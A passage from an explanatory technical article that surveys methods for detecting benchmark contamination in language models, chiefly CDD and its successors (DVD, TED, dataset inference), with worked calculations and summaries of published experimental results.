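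*DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting reworded benchmark items, counts an item with changed numbers as a contaminating variant. Its definition requires a variant to keep the same core information and reasoning, and one of its four ways of making variants is "numerical rewriting", which means choosing new values and recalculating the solution.

One of their examples shows that new numbers can change more than the answer. In the original problem, five real numbers add up to 8, their squares add up to 16, and the task is to find the largest possible value of one of them, which is 3.2. The variant changes the totals to 10 and 20. The average is then 2 and the average square is 4, which is only possible if all five numbers are 2. The general method still works, but a model could solve the variant by noticing this and never learn how to solve the original. (The paper is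 inconsistent about this example. Its text describes the change as numerical rewriting, but its table does not.)

Spiesberger and colleagues ask whether learning to solve the training problem is enough to solve the benchmark item. Diane's problem meets this criterion if the model learns the method, but not if it only memorises "47". A similarity score doesn't show which of these happened.

A stricter definition of contamination would require the training text to give away the benchmark answer. Lee and colleagues came close to this by not counting similar questions with different answers.

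The table shows which flags would be correct under each definition:

| Flagged pair | Gives away the answer | New numbers count (Liang and colleagues) | Learning one is enough to solve the other (Spiesberger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil and Diane | Wrong | Correct | Correct if the model learns the method |
| Five numbers with different totals | Wrong | Correct | Doubtful, because the variant has a shortcut |
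| Two group theory questions with the same options | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A hard logic puzzle and an easy one | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A search's measured precision can depend considerably on the definition of a match. In an invented example, a search flags 100 pairs, of which 40 are paraphrases with the same answer, 35 differ only in their numbers, and 25 are unrelated. Its precision is 40% if a match must have the same answer, and 75% if pairs that differ only in their numbers also count.

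Recall can move in the opposite direction. Suppose the search also missed 10 paraphrases and 60 pairs that differ only in their numbers. Recall is then 80% (40/50) under the strict definition but 52% (75/145) under the broader one. Reporting pairs that differ only in their numbers as a separate category lets readers calculate both.

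## Running CDD on a model whose training data is closed

CDD doesn't need the training text because it looks for repetition in a model's answers. Dong and colleagues reasoned that a model will keep giving an answer it has memorised, but can usually word an explanation or write a program in many ways when it has to work the answer out.

### Greedy answers and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. If the software always picks the most likely token, the result is the greedy answer, which should be the same every time. Otherwise, the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities.

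The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next word is "sum" with probability 0.8 or "total" with probability 0.2. At temperature 1, the software picks "sum" 80% of the time. At temperature 0.8, which CDD uses, the two probabilities become 0.757 and 0.134 before rescaling, so it picks "sum" 85% of the time. This share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0, so papers often call the greedy answer the answer at temperature 0.

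### The steps

To test one benchmark item:

1. Give the model the question without the reference answer, and save its greedy answer, s₀.
2. Ask the same question 50 more times at temperature 0.8, and save the samples s₁ to s₅₀.
3. Split every answer into tokens and cut it off after the first 100.
4. Compute the edit distance in tokens from each sample to the greedy answer, ED(sᵢ, s₀), with the same kind of table as for Janet's ducks.
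5. Find the share of samples that are close to the greedy answer. This is the peakedness.
6. Flag the item if the peakedness is above a threshold, ξ.

In symbols, with n samples:

ρ(d) = (number of samples with ED(sᵢ, s₀) = d) ÷ n

peakedness = sum of ρ(d) for all d from 0 to α × l

Here l is the length of the longest sample in tokens, and α sets how close a sample has to be. By default, α is 0.05 and ξ is 0.01. If the longest sample has 100 tokens, a close sample can differ by at most five edits. If it has 30, the limit is 1.5, so only one edit is allowed. Below 20 tokens, only exact copies count.

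With 50 samples, the peakedness can only be 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, so at a threshold of 0.01 a single close sample is enough to flag the item. If each sample has just a 2% chance of being close, CDD will flag the item 64% of the time. With 100 samples, CDD flags the item only if at least two are close, because one gives a peakedness of exactly 0.01, which isn't above the threshold.

Computing the distances takes little computation compared with a corpus search, since 50 tables of 100 by 100 cells total 500,000 cells per item. Generating the answers takes most of the computation. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so testing all of them at 51 answers each takes 67,269 answers.

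### A worked example

HumanEval's task 122 asks for a function that looks at the first k numbers in a list and adds up those with at most two digits. Dong and colleagues trained the model CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval, so that it saw each reference solution twice, and published ten of its answers to this task. The first is:

`return sum(x for x in arr[:k] if len(str(x)) <= 2)`

This is the reference solution with a different variable name. Suppose that it is the greedy answer and that the other nine are samples. Counting each word, number, operator and bracket as a token gives these distances:

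| Difference from the greedy answer | Samples | Token edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Extra square brackets | 2 | 2 |
| Different variable name | 2 | 3 |
| Extra square brackets and a different variable name | 1 | 5 |
| Extra comment | 1 | 7 |
| No check on the number of digits | 1 | 14 |
| Parts of the line in a different order | 1 | 15 |

The longest sample has 30 tokens, so a close sample can have at most one edit. Seven of the nine samples are essentially the same program, but only the exact copy counts as close. The peakedness is 1/9, or 0.11, still well above the 0.01 threshold, so CDD flags the task.

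The researchers trained another copy of CodeLlama on a different correct solution, which uses a loop. Five of its ten published answers are exact copies of that solution. If one of these is the greedy answer, the peakedness is at least 4/9, or about 0.44. A test that compared the answers with HumanEval's own one-line solution would have found little resemblance. Without training on HumanEval, CodeLlama gave ten different programs, most of them wrong.

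### How unusual is a repeated answer?

Dong and colleagues support their idea with a short calculation. If a model's tokens have an average probability of 0.95, the chance of sampling the same 100 tokens again is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006 (they report 0.005). Because this is so unlikely, they conclude that repeated answers are probably due to memorisation.

The result depends heavily on the probability per token and the length of the answer. The one-line program above has 23 tokens, and Sela reports that HumanEval's reference solutions average 69.

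| Probability per token | Chance of repeating 23 tokens | 69 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9% | 0.07% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 79% | 50% | 37% |

At a per-token probability of 0.99, a clean model would repeat a 100-token answer more than a third of the time. The argument therefore depends on the unproven assumption that clean models are less confident than that.

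CDD also draws 50 samples, which raises the chance of a repeat. Even with a per-token probability of 0.95, the chance that at least one sample is an exact copy is 26% for 100 tokens and 77% for 69 tokens. Counting near copies would raise both figures.

An average token probability of 0.95 can also come from 90 tokens that are certain and ten that are each a toss-up between two options. The chance of a repeat is then 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. That chance depends mostly on how many times the model could reasonably have written something else, which is rare in a short function with one obvious solution and common in a long explanation.

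Measurements are better evidence than the calculation. In an experiment with CodeLlama, 0.35% of sampled answers were exact matches before the model was trained on HumanEval. After training on the benchmark once, mixed with 50,000 other code examples, the share was more than 20 times as high.

### The DetCon trial

To test CDD on a larger scale, Dong and colleagues built DetCon, a set of 2,224 detection tasks. Each task pairs a model with a benchmark item, and the goal is to determine whether the model trained on that item. The model had trained on the item in half of the tasks.

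The researchers contaminated the models themselves. They trained CodeLlama-7B and CodeGen-6.7B on HumanEval, and Llama2-7B and Bloom-7B on GSM8K, which they use to test reasoning. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of training that adds a small number of parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained the models on the items up to 20 times, either alone or mixed with up to 10,000 times as much other data. Some models trained on the original items and others on rephrased items with a different correct solution, written mostly by ChatGPT.

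The table shows accuracy, and guessing would score about 0.5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, and Min-k% Prob uses only the text's least likely tokens.

| Method | Code | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap, characters | 0.484 | 0.564 |
| 13-gram overlap, tokens | 0.541 | 0.656 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.524 | 0.592 |
| Perplexity of the reference answer | 0.513 | 0.497 |
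| Min-k% Prob of the reference answer | 0.563 | 0.527 |
| LLM judge (ChatGPT) | 0.535 | 0.509 |
| CDD | **0.715** | **0.706** |

CDD was the most accurate in both domains, by 15 percentage points on code and 5 on reasoning. The paper's headline figures, relative improvements of 30.2% and 21.8%, come from averaging accuracy with two other measures.

One of those measures is the F1 score, which makes it possible to work out the types of error. CDD's F1 scores were 0.694 on code and 0.765 on reasoning. If half of the tasks in each domain were contaminated, the results were roughly:

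| | Contaminated items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 65% | 22% |
| Reasoning | 96% | 55% |

On reasoning, CDD caught nearly all the contaminated items but also flagged more than half of the clean ones, as one would expect from a rule that needs only one close sample in 50. A higher threshold would probably have worked better there, because a randomly chosen contaminated item had a higher peakedness than a clean one about 85% of the time. The researchers chose α and ξ by intuition, and they note that other values could improve the results.

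The comparison with other methods is weak evidence of how well they search a corpus, because DetCon provides the question, the reference answer, the model and its sampled answers, but no training text. The n-gram test and the LLM judge were designed for training text, so here they were used for a different task. The embedding test used embeddings from the model under investigation, which is a text generator, so its poor results don't show how well a model trained to recognise similar texts would find duplicates in a corpus.

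CDD's advantage was largest when the models had trained on rephrased items. The perplexity and Min-k% tests measure how predictable the original answer is, so a model that has memorised a different answer can easily pass them. In an extended version of the paper, Dong and colleagues also trained models on three versions of each item at once. CDD's accuracy was 0.696, compared with 0.581 for the LLM judge, the next best method.

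All of these results are for models of about 7 billion parameters, and Sela's later tests on much smaller ones were far less favourable.

### Results for ChatGPT

Dong and colleagues then applied CDD to two versions of the model behind ChatGPT, released in June and November 2023. They used much stricter settings than in DetCon:

| | Default | ChatGPT test |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.05 | 0 |
| ξ | 0.01 | 0.2 |
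| What counts as close | Up to 5 edits in 100 tokens | An exact copy |
| Close samples needed, out of 50 | 1 | 11 |

The CodeLlama answers to task 122 would not count as contaminated under the stricter rule, because only one sample in nine exactly matches the greedy answer. The stricter rule should produce far fewer false positives, but its error rate is unknown, because the researchers varied α and ξ one at a time on DetCon and give no figure for this combination.

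They also made two test sets for comparison. For the first, they rewrote HumanEval by changing the function signatures, translating the instructions into German, French and Chinese, and showing different example tests. They kept the hidden tests that decide whether a program is correct. The second set has 90 of the easiest CodeForces problems published since May 2023, after the models' training data ended.

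| Test set | Flagged, June version | Flagged, November version | Solved, June version | Solved, November version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 23.8% | 41.5% | 61.3% | 72.5% |
| Rewritten HumanEval | 9.8% | 11.0% | 43.0% | 46.8% |
| New CodeForces problems | 0% | 0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |

For HumanEval, these percentages correspond to 39 and 68 of the 164 tasks. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT had probably trained on HumanEval and that the contamination had worsened over time.

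### Other explanations for the ChatGPT result

ChatGPT might also repeat itself because of how OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. All the models in DetCon were base models, trained only to continue text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant with further training, often called alignment. This usually includes rewarding the model for answers that people prefer. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this pushes the model towards the answers with the highest reward and away from alternatives. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model, but the answers still become less varied.

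*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) finds that alignment typically reduces the number of plausible next tokens at each step by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, the number can fall from about 12 to 1.2. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites evidence that aligned models are worse than base models even at generating random numbers, because they keep producing the same ones.

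The extended paper by Dong and colleagues has results that fit this explanation. They ran CDD on HumanEval with a range of open models, using the same strict settings as for ChatGPT. In all three families with both types of model, the version trained to follow instructions had more flagged tasks:

| Model | Base version flagged | Instruction-tuned version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 7.3% | 13.4% |
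| Deepseek-Coder-6.7b | 10.4% | 15.9% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7b | 4.9% | 18.9% |

The researchers suggest that the instruction data contained reworded benchmark items. That is possible, but training that only made the answers less varied would produce the same pattern, and CDD can't distinguish between the two. The base version of CodeLlama-7b also has a result of 7.3%, although DetCon treats it as clean. Either the model had already trained on some HumanEval tasks, as the researchers acknowledge is possible, or even the strict rule produces some false positives.

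Another possibility is that models that are better at programming give more consistent answers. The open models provide some evidence against this. CodeLlama-70b solved 43% of HumanEval and CodeLlama-7b only 22%, but their flagged shares were almost the same (7.9% and 7.3%). Among instruction-tuned models, the chat version of CodeQwen solved slightly more tasks than the June version of ChatGPT (63.7% against 61.3%) and had a somewhat lower flagged share (18.9% against 23.8%). Ordinary instruction training could therefore account for much of the June result. The November version's 41.5% is harder to explain this way, although none of the open models solved as many tasks.

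The drop on rewritten HumanEval tasks is the strongest evidence for contamination. The problems were the same, so their difficulty alone doesn't explain the repetition. However, translating the instructions may have made them harder for the model to understand, and a less confident model gives more varied answers. The share of tasks solved also fell by 18 and 26 percentage points, which could be because the model could no longer use memorised answers, because of the translation, or both.

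The CodeForces result is much weaker evidence. The models solved fewer than 8% of these problems, so they probably had no consistent approach to most of them, and their answers would vary even if CDD worked badly. A better comparison would use new problems about as easy as HumanEval's and in the same format.

### Scoring without the repeated answers

Dong and colleagues also proposed a way to correct a contaminated model's score, called TED (Trustworthy Evaluation via output Distribution). It uses the same samples as CDD but discards two kinds:

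- samples within two token edits of the greedy answer, because these are the most likely to come from memory
- duplicates of another sample

The model's corrected score is the share of the remaining samples that are correct. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benchmark up to 20 times:

| Times the model saw the benchmark | 0 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 21.9% | 25.7% | 55.3% | 84.6% | 93.0% |
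| Score with TED | 20.9% | 24.1% | 36.4% | 32.1% | 30.8% |

TED removed most of the inflation and hardly changed the clean model's score. Nearly all of the reduction came from discarding samples near the greedy answer, which on its own lowered the final score from 93.0% to 32.0%. Removing duplicates alone lowered it only to 83.1%. For ChatGPT on HumanEval, TED lowered the June version's score from 61.3% to 55.4% and the November version's from 72.5% to 59.6%, narrowing the gap between them from 11 points to 4.

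The correction can also penalise a model for consistently producing the same correct answer. Suppose that 40 of 50 samples are the same correct program, and that the other ten all differ and three of them are correct. TED lowers the score from 86% to 30%, whether the model memorised the program or can reliably solve the problem without having memorised it.

Later experiments show that TED's correction can fail badly. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LNE-Blocking*, trained Llama 3.1 on GSM8K's test questions and compared its corrected scores with the clean model's 71.9%. TED gave 72.3% after light contamination, but 30.6% after moderate and 5.0% after heavy contamination. When nearly all the samples are memorised, the ones TED keeps are mostly failed attempts.

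An average can also look right when the scores for individual questions are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, therefore compared a contaminated Llama 2 with a clean one on each GSM8K question. They measured how often each model solved the question in 50 attempts, then averaged the differences, giving each difficulty level equal weight. The average difference was 32.6 percentage points without any correction and 32.5 with TED. The researchers were promoting a competing method in both papers, but TED also made little difference on the other two models they tested.

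## Where CDD fails

CDD misses a contaminated item if the model's answers to it still vary, and it wrongly flags a clean item if the answers happen to be alike. Dong and colleagues found CDD more accurate than other methods on models of about 7 billion parameters. In later experiments with smaller models, reworded items or reasoning models, it was often no better than guessing.

### Contamination without a memorised answer

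Sela ran 144 experiments on Pythia, a family of open research models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For GSM8K, each training set had 300 ordinary problems plus 0, 1, 5 or 10 copies of each of 100 "contaminated" problems. Sela then tested whether CDD could distinguish those 100 from another 100 that the model had not trained on. The MATH experiments had the same design, and the HumanEval experiments used fewer tasks.

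Sela also varied the number of trainable parameters. In LoRA, a setting called the rank controls how many parameters training adds. For the 410-million-parameter model, rank 8 gives 786,000 trainable parameters and rank 256 gives 25 million. Full fine-tuning trains all 410 million of the model's own parameters.

Sela compared CDD with perplexity and Min-k% Prob (based on the least likely 20% of tokens). Both need the model's token probabilities and treat predictable text as a sign of contamination. Sela gave every method the threshold that worked best on the test items, which favours all of them, including CDD.

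The table shows accuracy for the 410-million-parameter model, with CDD first and perplexity second. Guessing would score 0.50. Training made three passes through the training set, so even an item with only one copy was used three times.

| Training | Copies | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 0.50 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.58 |
| | 5 | 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.64 |
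| | 10 | 0.51 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.73 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.64 |
| | 5 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.97 | 0.53 / 0.95 |
| | 10 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.77 |
| | 5 | 0.51 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 1.00 | 0.51 / 0.98 |
| | 10 | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.51 / 0.98 |

With one copy of each item, CDD never scored above 0.53. Its accuracy passed 0.55 in only 7 of these 27 experiments, compared with 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-k% Prob. Both methods beat CDD wherever any of the three did better than chance.

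One GSM8K problem shows the difference between learning from an item and memorising it. Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more, leaving her with 29. After training on ten copies at rank 8, the model had picked up the style of GSM8K solutions, but its greedy answer was 42 and a sampled answer was 38. After full fine-tuning, both answers repeated the training solution, and CDD can detect only this second case.

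Changing CDD's settings did not help much. Sela tried 14 values for the distance limit, the temperature and the number of samples, and the best accuracy at rank 8 was 0.53. CDD also failed consistently across nine random choices of GSM8K problems, with an average accuracy of 0.502.

### Why the change is so sudden

CDD went from useless to accurate over a fairly narrow range of training. At rank 8 with ten copies, for instance, training for 20 epochs instead of three raised CDD's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.51 to 0.92.

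A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that each of the 100 tokens in a sample has the same chance of matching the greedy answer, and that a mismatch doesn't affect the tokens after it. With CDD's default limit of five edits, the results are:

| Chance that a token matches | Chance that a sample is close | Chance that CDD flags the item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 0.16% | 7% |
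| 0.90 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 62% | Almost 100% |

Training could raise the chance per token from 0.60 to 0.80, which would clearly lower perplexity, and CDD would still flag almost nothing. Between 0.85 and 0.90, CDD goes from missing most items to flagging most of them. Real models probably need an even higher chance per token, because one different word often changes the rest of an answer.

The table also applies to clean items. If a model is confident enough to match 90% of the tokens on an item without having trained on it, CDD flags that item 95% of the time.

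### What small models can show

Sela warns against extending these results to larger models, which tend to memorise more from the same number of repetitions. The 410-million-parameter model is about 17 times smaller than those in the original CDD experiments, so CDD's miss rates on it provide little evidence about the miss rate for a leading model. The experiments do establish that CDD can fail to detect contamination even when a model has trained on ten copies of a benchmark item and its token probabilities show the effect.

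Sela suggests that CDD's success depends on the absolute number of trainable parameters. At rank 8, a 7-billion-parameter model has about 4 million trainable parameters, far more than a small model has, which could explain why CDD worked in the original experiments.

Sela's results don't fit this well. Full fine-tuning of the 160-million-parameter model changes 162 million parameters, over six times as many as rank 256 does in the larger model. Yet with ten copies of each GSM8K item, CDD scored 0.50 on the fully fine-tuned small model and 0.92 on the larger model at rank 256. Model size evidently matters too. Training more parameters also doesn't always help, since CDD did worse with full fine-tuning than with rank 256 on both HumanEval and MATH. Sela doesn't have a clear explanation for the differences between datasets.

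Perplexity's good results may not carry over to large models either. In these experiments, the contaminated items made up a large part of a small training set and the model saw them at the end of training, whereas a benchmark item on a web page is one of billions of texts in pretraining. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on finding contamination from a model's internal activations, reports that probability-based methods perform near chance when the seen and unseen items are otherwise interchangeable. It also cites an activation-based detector that performed close to chance on texts that appeared only once or twice in training.

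### Semantic duplicates

In the original experiments, CDD had its largest advantage on rephrased items. Liang and colleagues got a very different result. They had GPT-4o rewrite problems from Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) by replacing people and objects, changing the setting, choosing new numbers or reordering the narrative. GPT-4o then checked the rewrites. (As with the age riddles, it is debatable whether a problem with new numbers is still the same problem.) They trained Qwen2.5 models on the rewritten problems and tested whether detectors could identify the originals as contaminated.

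The table gives AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The first number is for CDD and the second is for DVD, the detector that Liang and colleagues propose.

| Dataset and training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, full fine-tuning | 0.494 / 0.744 | 0.495 / 0.747 | 0.512 / 0.734 | 0.507 / 0.667 |
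| Omni-MATH, LoRA | 0.501 / 0.771 | 0.503 / 0.745 | 0.513 / 0.731 | 0.507 / 0.715 |
| SuperGPQA, full fine-tuning | 0.496 / 0.770 | 0.504 / 0.708 | 0.518 / 0.740 | 0.503 / 0.743 |
| SuperGPQA, LoRA | 0.520 / 0.674 | 0.517 / 0.737 | 0.584 / 0.700 | 0.600 / 0.751 |

CDD performed close to chance in almost every case. The exceptions were the two larger models trained with LoRA on SuperGPQA, where its AUC was still at most 0.600. In the original experiments, the AUC was 0.761 on code and 0.846 on reasoning, for original and rephrased items together.

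The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Dong and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Rephrased items with another correct solution | New names, settings, numbers or narrative order |
| Models | Base models of about 7 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 32 billion |
| Training | LoRA, up to 20 times through the data | Full fine-tuning once through, or LoRA ten times |
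| Clean cases | Answers from models without the extra training | Uncontaminated items from the model's test set |

The kind of rewriting probably matters. Dong and colleagues' formula for a contaminated variant keeps the question and changes only the answer, although a footnote says they also rephrased the data. A model that has memorised the new answer needs to recognise only a lightly changed question. In the later experiment, the question could have a new story and new numbers, and GPT-4o was instructed to write four versions of each problem. Several versions with different answers give the model no single text to repeat. That can't be the whole explanation, because CDD still had an accuracy of about 0.70 when Dong and colleagues tested it with three versions of each item.

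Another explanation is that the models in the later experiment didn't train on the variants enough to memorise them. Sela found that CDD also fails on exact copies after light training. Liang and colleagues don't report a CDD score for the same models trained on the original problems for the same time. Without that comparison, their results can't show how much of the failure is due to the rewriting.

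The clean cases in the original experiment were also easier to tell apart from the contaminated ones because they came from models that had received none of the extra training. That training may have made a model's answers more uniform in general, in which case CDD could score well by detecting which models had received it, without detecting which items they had seen. An auditor usually has one model and needs to know which items, if any, are contaminated.

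Liang and colleagues offer a less convincing explanation. They argue that CDD missed the contamination because the two versions of a question look different. In one of their examples, "16 students" becomes "A group of sixteen participants". But CDD only compares the model's answers to the original question with one another, so it presumably missed the contamination because those answers varied.

### A detector that looks for uneven confidence

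DVD (Detection via Variance of generation Distribution) also samples 50 answers to a question, but it doesn't rely on the answers being similar. Its premise is that a model trained on a variant will sometimes follow a memorised solution and sometimes depart from it, so its confidence will vary between answers.

For each answer, DVD adds up the log probabilities of the 20 least likely tokens and divides the total by the answer's length:

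D = (sum of the 20 lowest log probabilities) ÷ (number of tokens in the answer)

The item's score is the variance of D over the 50 answers. If a share p of the answers follow a memorised solution, with an average D of m, and the rest have an average of u, then

variance = average variance within the two groups + p × (1 − p) × (m − u)²

Suppose that m is −0.1, u is −0.5, and the variance within each group is 0.0025. These numbers are invented, but they show how the score behaves:

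| Share of answers that follow a memorised solution | Variance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 0.0169 |
| 50% | 0.0425 |
| 100% | 0.0025 |

DVD's score is highest when the model follows the memorised solution half the time. If the model always follows it, the score drops to that of a clean item. CDD does best in that situation, so the two detectors could complement each other. Liang and colleagues report that DVD's AUC stayed high as they trained the models for longer, but their training may never have reached full memorisation.

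DVD had the highest AUC in 15 of the 16 combinations in the table. The exception was Omni-MATH with the fully fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, where Min-K%++, a refined version of Min-k% Prob, had an AUC of 0.681 against DVD's 0.667. An AUC around 0.74 is still modest, because a clean item outscores a contaminated one about a quarter of the time. DVD also needs token probabilities, so it can't replace CDD for a model that returns only text. Its AUC is also sensitive to the number of tokens counted, and on one model it fell from 0.75 with 22 tokens to about 0.58 at the extremes of the range tested.

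On SuperGPQA, a loss-based detector, which should treat predictable answers as a sign of contamination, had AUCs between 0.33 and 0.41, so the contaminated items were usually less predictable than the clean ones. Training on a variant is unlikely to make the original answer harder to predict, so the two groups may have differed from the start, for example in difficulty. If so, that difference could have affected DVD's scores as well.

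### Clean items with repetitive answers

Short answers cause false alarms even when a model guesses at random. Suppose it answers a four-option question with a single letter. If its greedy answer is B, each sample has a 25% chance of also being B. The chance that at least one of 50 samples matches is over 99.999%, so CDD's default rule flags practically every such question.

The stricter rule from the ChatGPT test, which requires at least 11 exact copies out of 50, would still flag the random guesser 74% of the time. A model that consistently chose the correct option would nearly always trigger it. Asking for an explanation before the answer letter gives CDD more text to compare, but the result depends on how varied the explanations are.

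Formulaic answers cause a milder version of the same problem. A solution to a word problem often begins by restating the facts in order, and the 100-token cut-off gives that opening more weight. Reference solutions average 98 tokens in Sela's GSM8K sample and 193 in the MATH sample. If a model's solutions are about as long, CDD compares all of a typical GSM8K answer but only the first half of a typical MATH answer.

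Post-training can make almost any answer more uniform, as the higher flagged shares of instruction-tuned code models suggest. This affects the threshold more than the ranking of items, so CDD can raise false alarms even when its AUC is high. Suppose a base model gives clean items a peakedness of 0 and contaminated ones 0.3, and instruction training raises these to 0.2 and 0.5. The contaminated items still score higher, so the AUC stays at 1, but the default threshold of 0.01 now flags the clean items too.

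### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Developers usually train them on examples of such reasoning, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that a checker accepts. Both the long outputs and the reinforcement learning create problems for CDD.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested CDD and nine other detectors. They split six mathematics and science benchmarks in half, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on thousands of other problems plus several copies of the questions in one half, with worked solutions written by a stronger model. For Qwen, this contamination raised the average score by 8.8 percentage points.

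Next, they continued training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on questions from outside the benchmarks. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The table gives two detectors' average AUC for telling the two halves of the benchmarks apart. Loss, here calculated on the model's own answers, is higher when the model assigns them a lower probability.

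| Model | Detector | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CDD | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| | Loss | 0.755 | 0.613 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | CDD | 0.578 | 0.559 |
| | Loss | 0.853 | 0.680 |

Reinforcement learning concealed much of the evidence used by loss-based tests, but CDD was already weak before reinforcement learning started. It may have been slightly better than guessing. On OlympiadBench, the largest of the benchmarks with 674 questions, its AUC before reinforcement learning was about 0.56 for both models, with a standard error of roughly 0.02. The results for each year's AIME are much less reliable, because 15 questions in each half give a standard error of about 0.11.

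The contaminated Qwen model still had an advantage after reinforcement learning, even though the evidence of contamination was gone. It scored 45.6% on average, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same training without the benchmark questions.

Wang and colleagues trace the concealment to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the model. They theorize that clipping mostly suppresses unusual correct answers, which are more common for unseen questions, so the model's confidence on those questions catches up with its confidence on seen ones. Without clipping, the AUC of loss for Qwen fell to 0.73 rather than 0.61.

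They also tried contamination as the last training step, training four existing reasoning models only on half of the benchmark questions, with full working. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%. CDD's average AUC was between 0.499 and 0.557, and the other detectors were not much better. The models became more confident on both seen and unseen questions, probably because they had learned how to reason about that kind of problem instead of memorising particular solutions.

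These tests did not use CDD's usual settings. The researchers sampled eight answers per question instead of 50, and counted a sample as close to the greedy answer if the two differed by up to half the length of the longest sample, because this worked better than the alternatives they tried. They also don't mention the usual cut-off at 100 tokens. Their models could write up to 32,768 tokens, so the first 100 could be as little as 0.3% of an answer. Those tokens typically restate the question or plan the answer, so they could look similar across samples whether or not the model had seen the item.

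Removing the cut-off can instead leave a contaminated item with no near-copies, because two workings of several thousand tokens can reach the same answer by different routes. Comparing only the final part would shorten the texts but may discard evidence. For one contaminated model, Wang and colleagues found that loss had an AUC of 0.75 when calculated on the working alone and 0.64 on the text after it.

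Reinforcement learning also made the models' answers less random overall. That should produce more false alarms at a fixed threshold, for the same reason that instruction training does, but the AUC figures can't show whether it did.

### Contamination from ordinary pretraining

In all these experiments, researchers added the benchmark items themselves, usually in several copies and near the end of training. Mathis (2025), in the Vienna University of Technology thesis *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, tested CDD on contamination that had not been added deliberately. The thesis introduces MathCONTA, a set of 100 mathematics problems with answers. Half come from OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages that some models trained on. The other half come from offline documents and 2025 competitions.

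Mathis tuned each detector on one part of the set and tested it on the rest. CDD, Min-k% Prob and n-gram accuracy (how well a model can continue an item word for word) all failed to reliably separate seen problems from new ones. Combining them did not help significantly. Mathis suggests that incidental exposure during pretraining leaves a weaker signal than fine-tuning does.

The set is too small to rule out a weak signal. Even if all 100 problems had been used for testing, an accuracy near 50% would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. But a signal that weak would be little help in deciding whether a particular item was contaminated.

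*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* covers more models and datasets, but CDD is not among the three methods it tests. It is still relevant, because it shows how the alternatives perform outside the conditions their designers chose. The researchers applied the methods to 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Adding up the results in their tables gives these totals:

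| Method | What it checks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Whether the model finds a dataset more familiar than similar data it has not seen | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The same, but with artificial text in place of the unseen data | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | Whether the model becomes less confident when the prompt includes another item from the dataset | 71 of 144 |

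CoDeC's total counts uncertain results as wrong, so it isn't directly comparable with guessing. All three methods need token probabilities. They also judge whole datasets, which should be easier than judging single items, as CDD does.

LLM Dataset Inference did best, but it needs unseen data of the same kind as the suspect data. To check whether the OLMo 2 models had trained on a benchmark's training questions, the researchers used its test questions as the unseen data. The method flagged MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, for all three model sizes, although OLMo 2 had trained on neither. This may be because the training and test questions differ in difficulty or style.

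Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had too little data with 2,000 texts per dataset, about the size of a benchmark, and gave the right result in 12 of 32 cases. It gave the right result in 23 of the same 32 cases with artificial text from a generator that had trained on nearly the full datasets.

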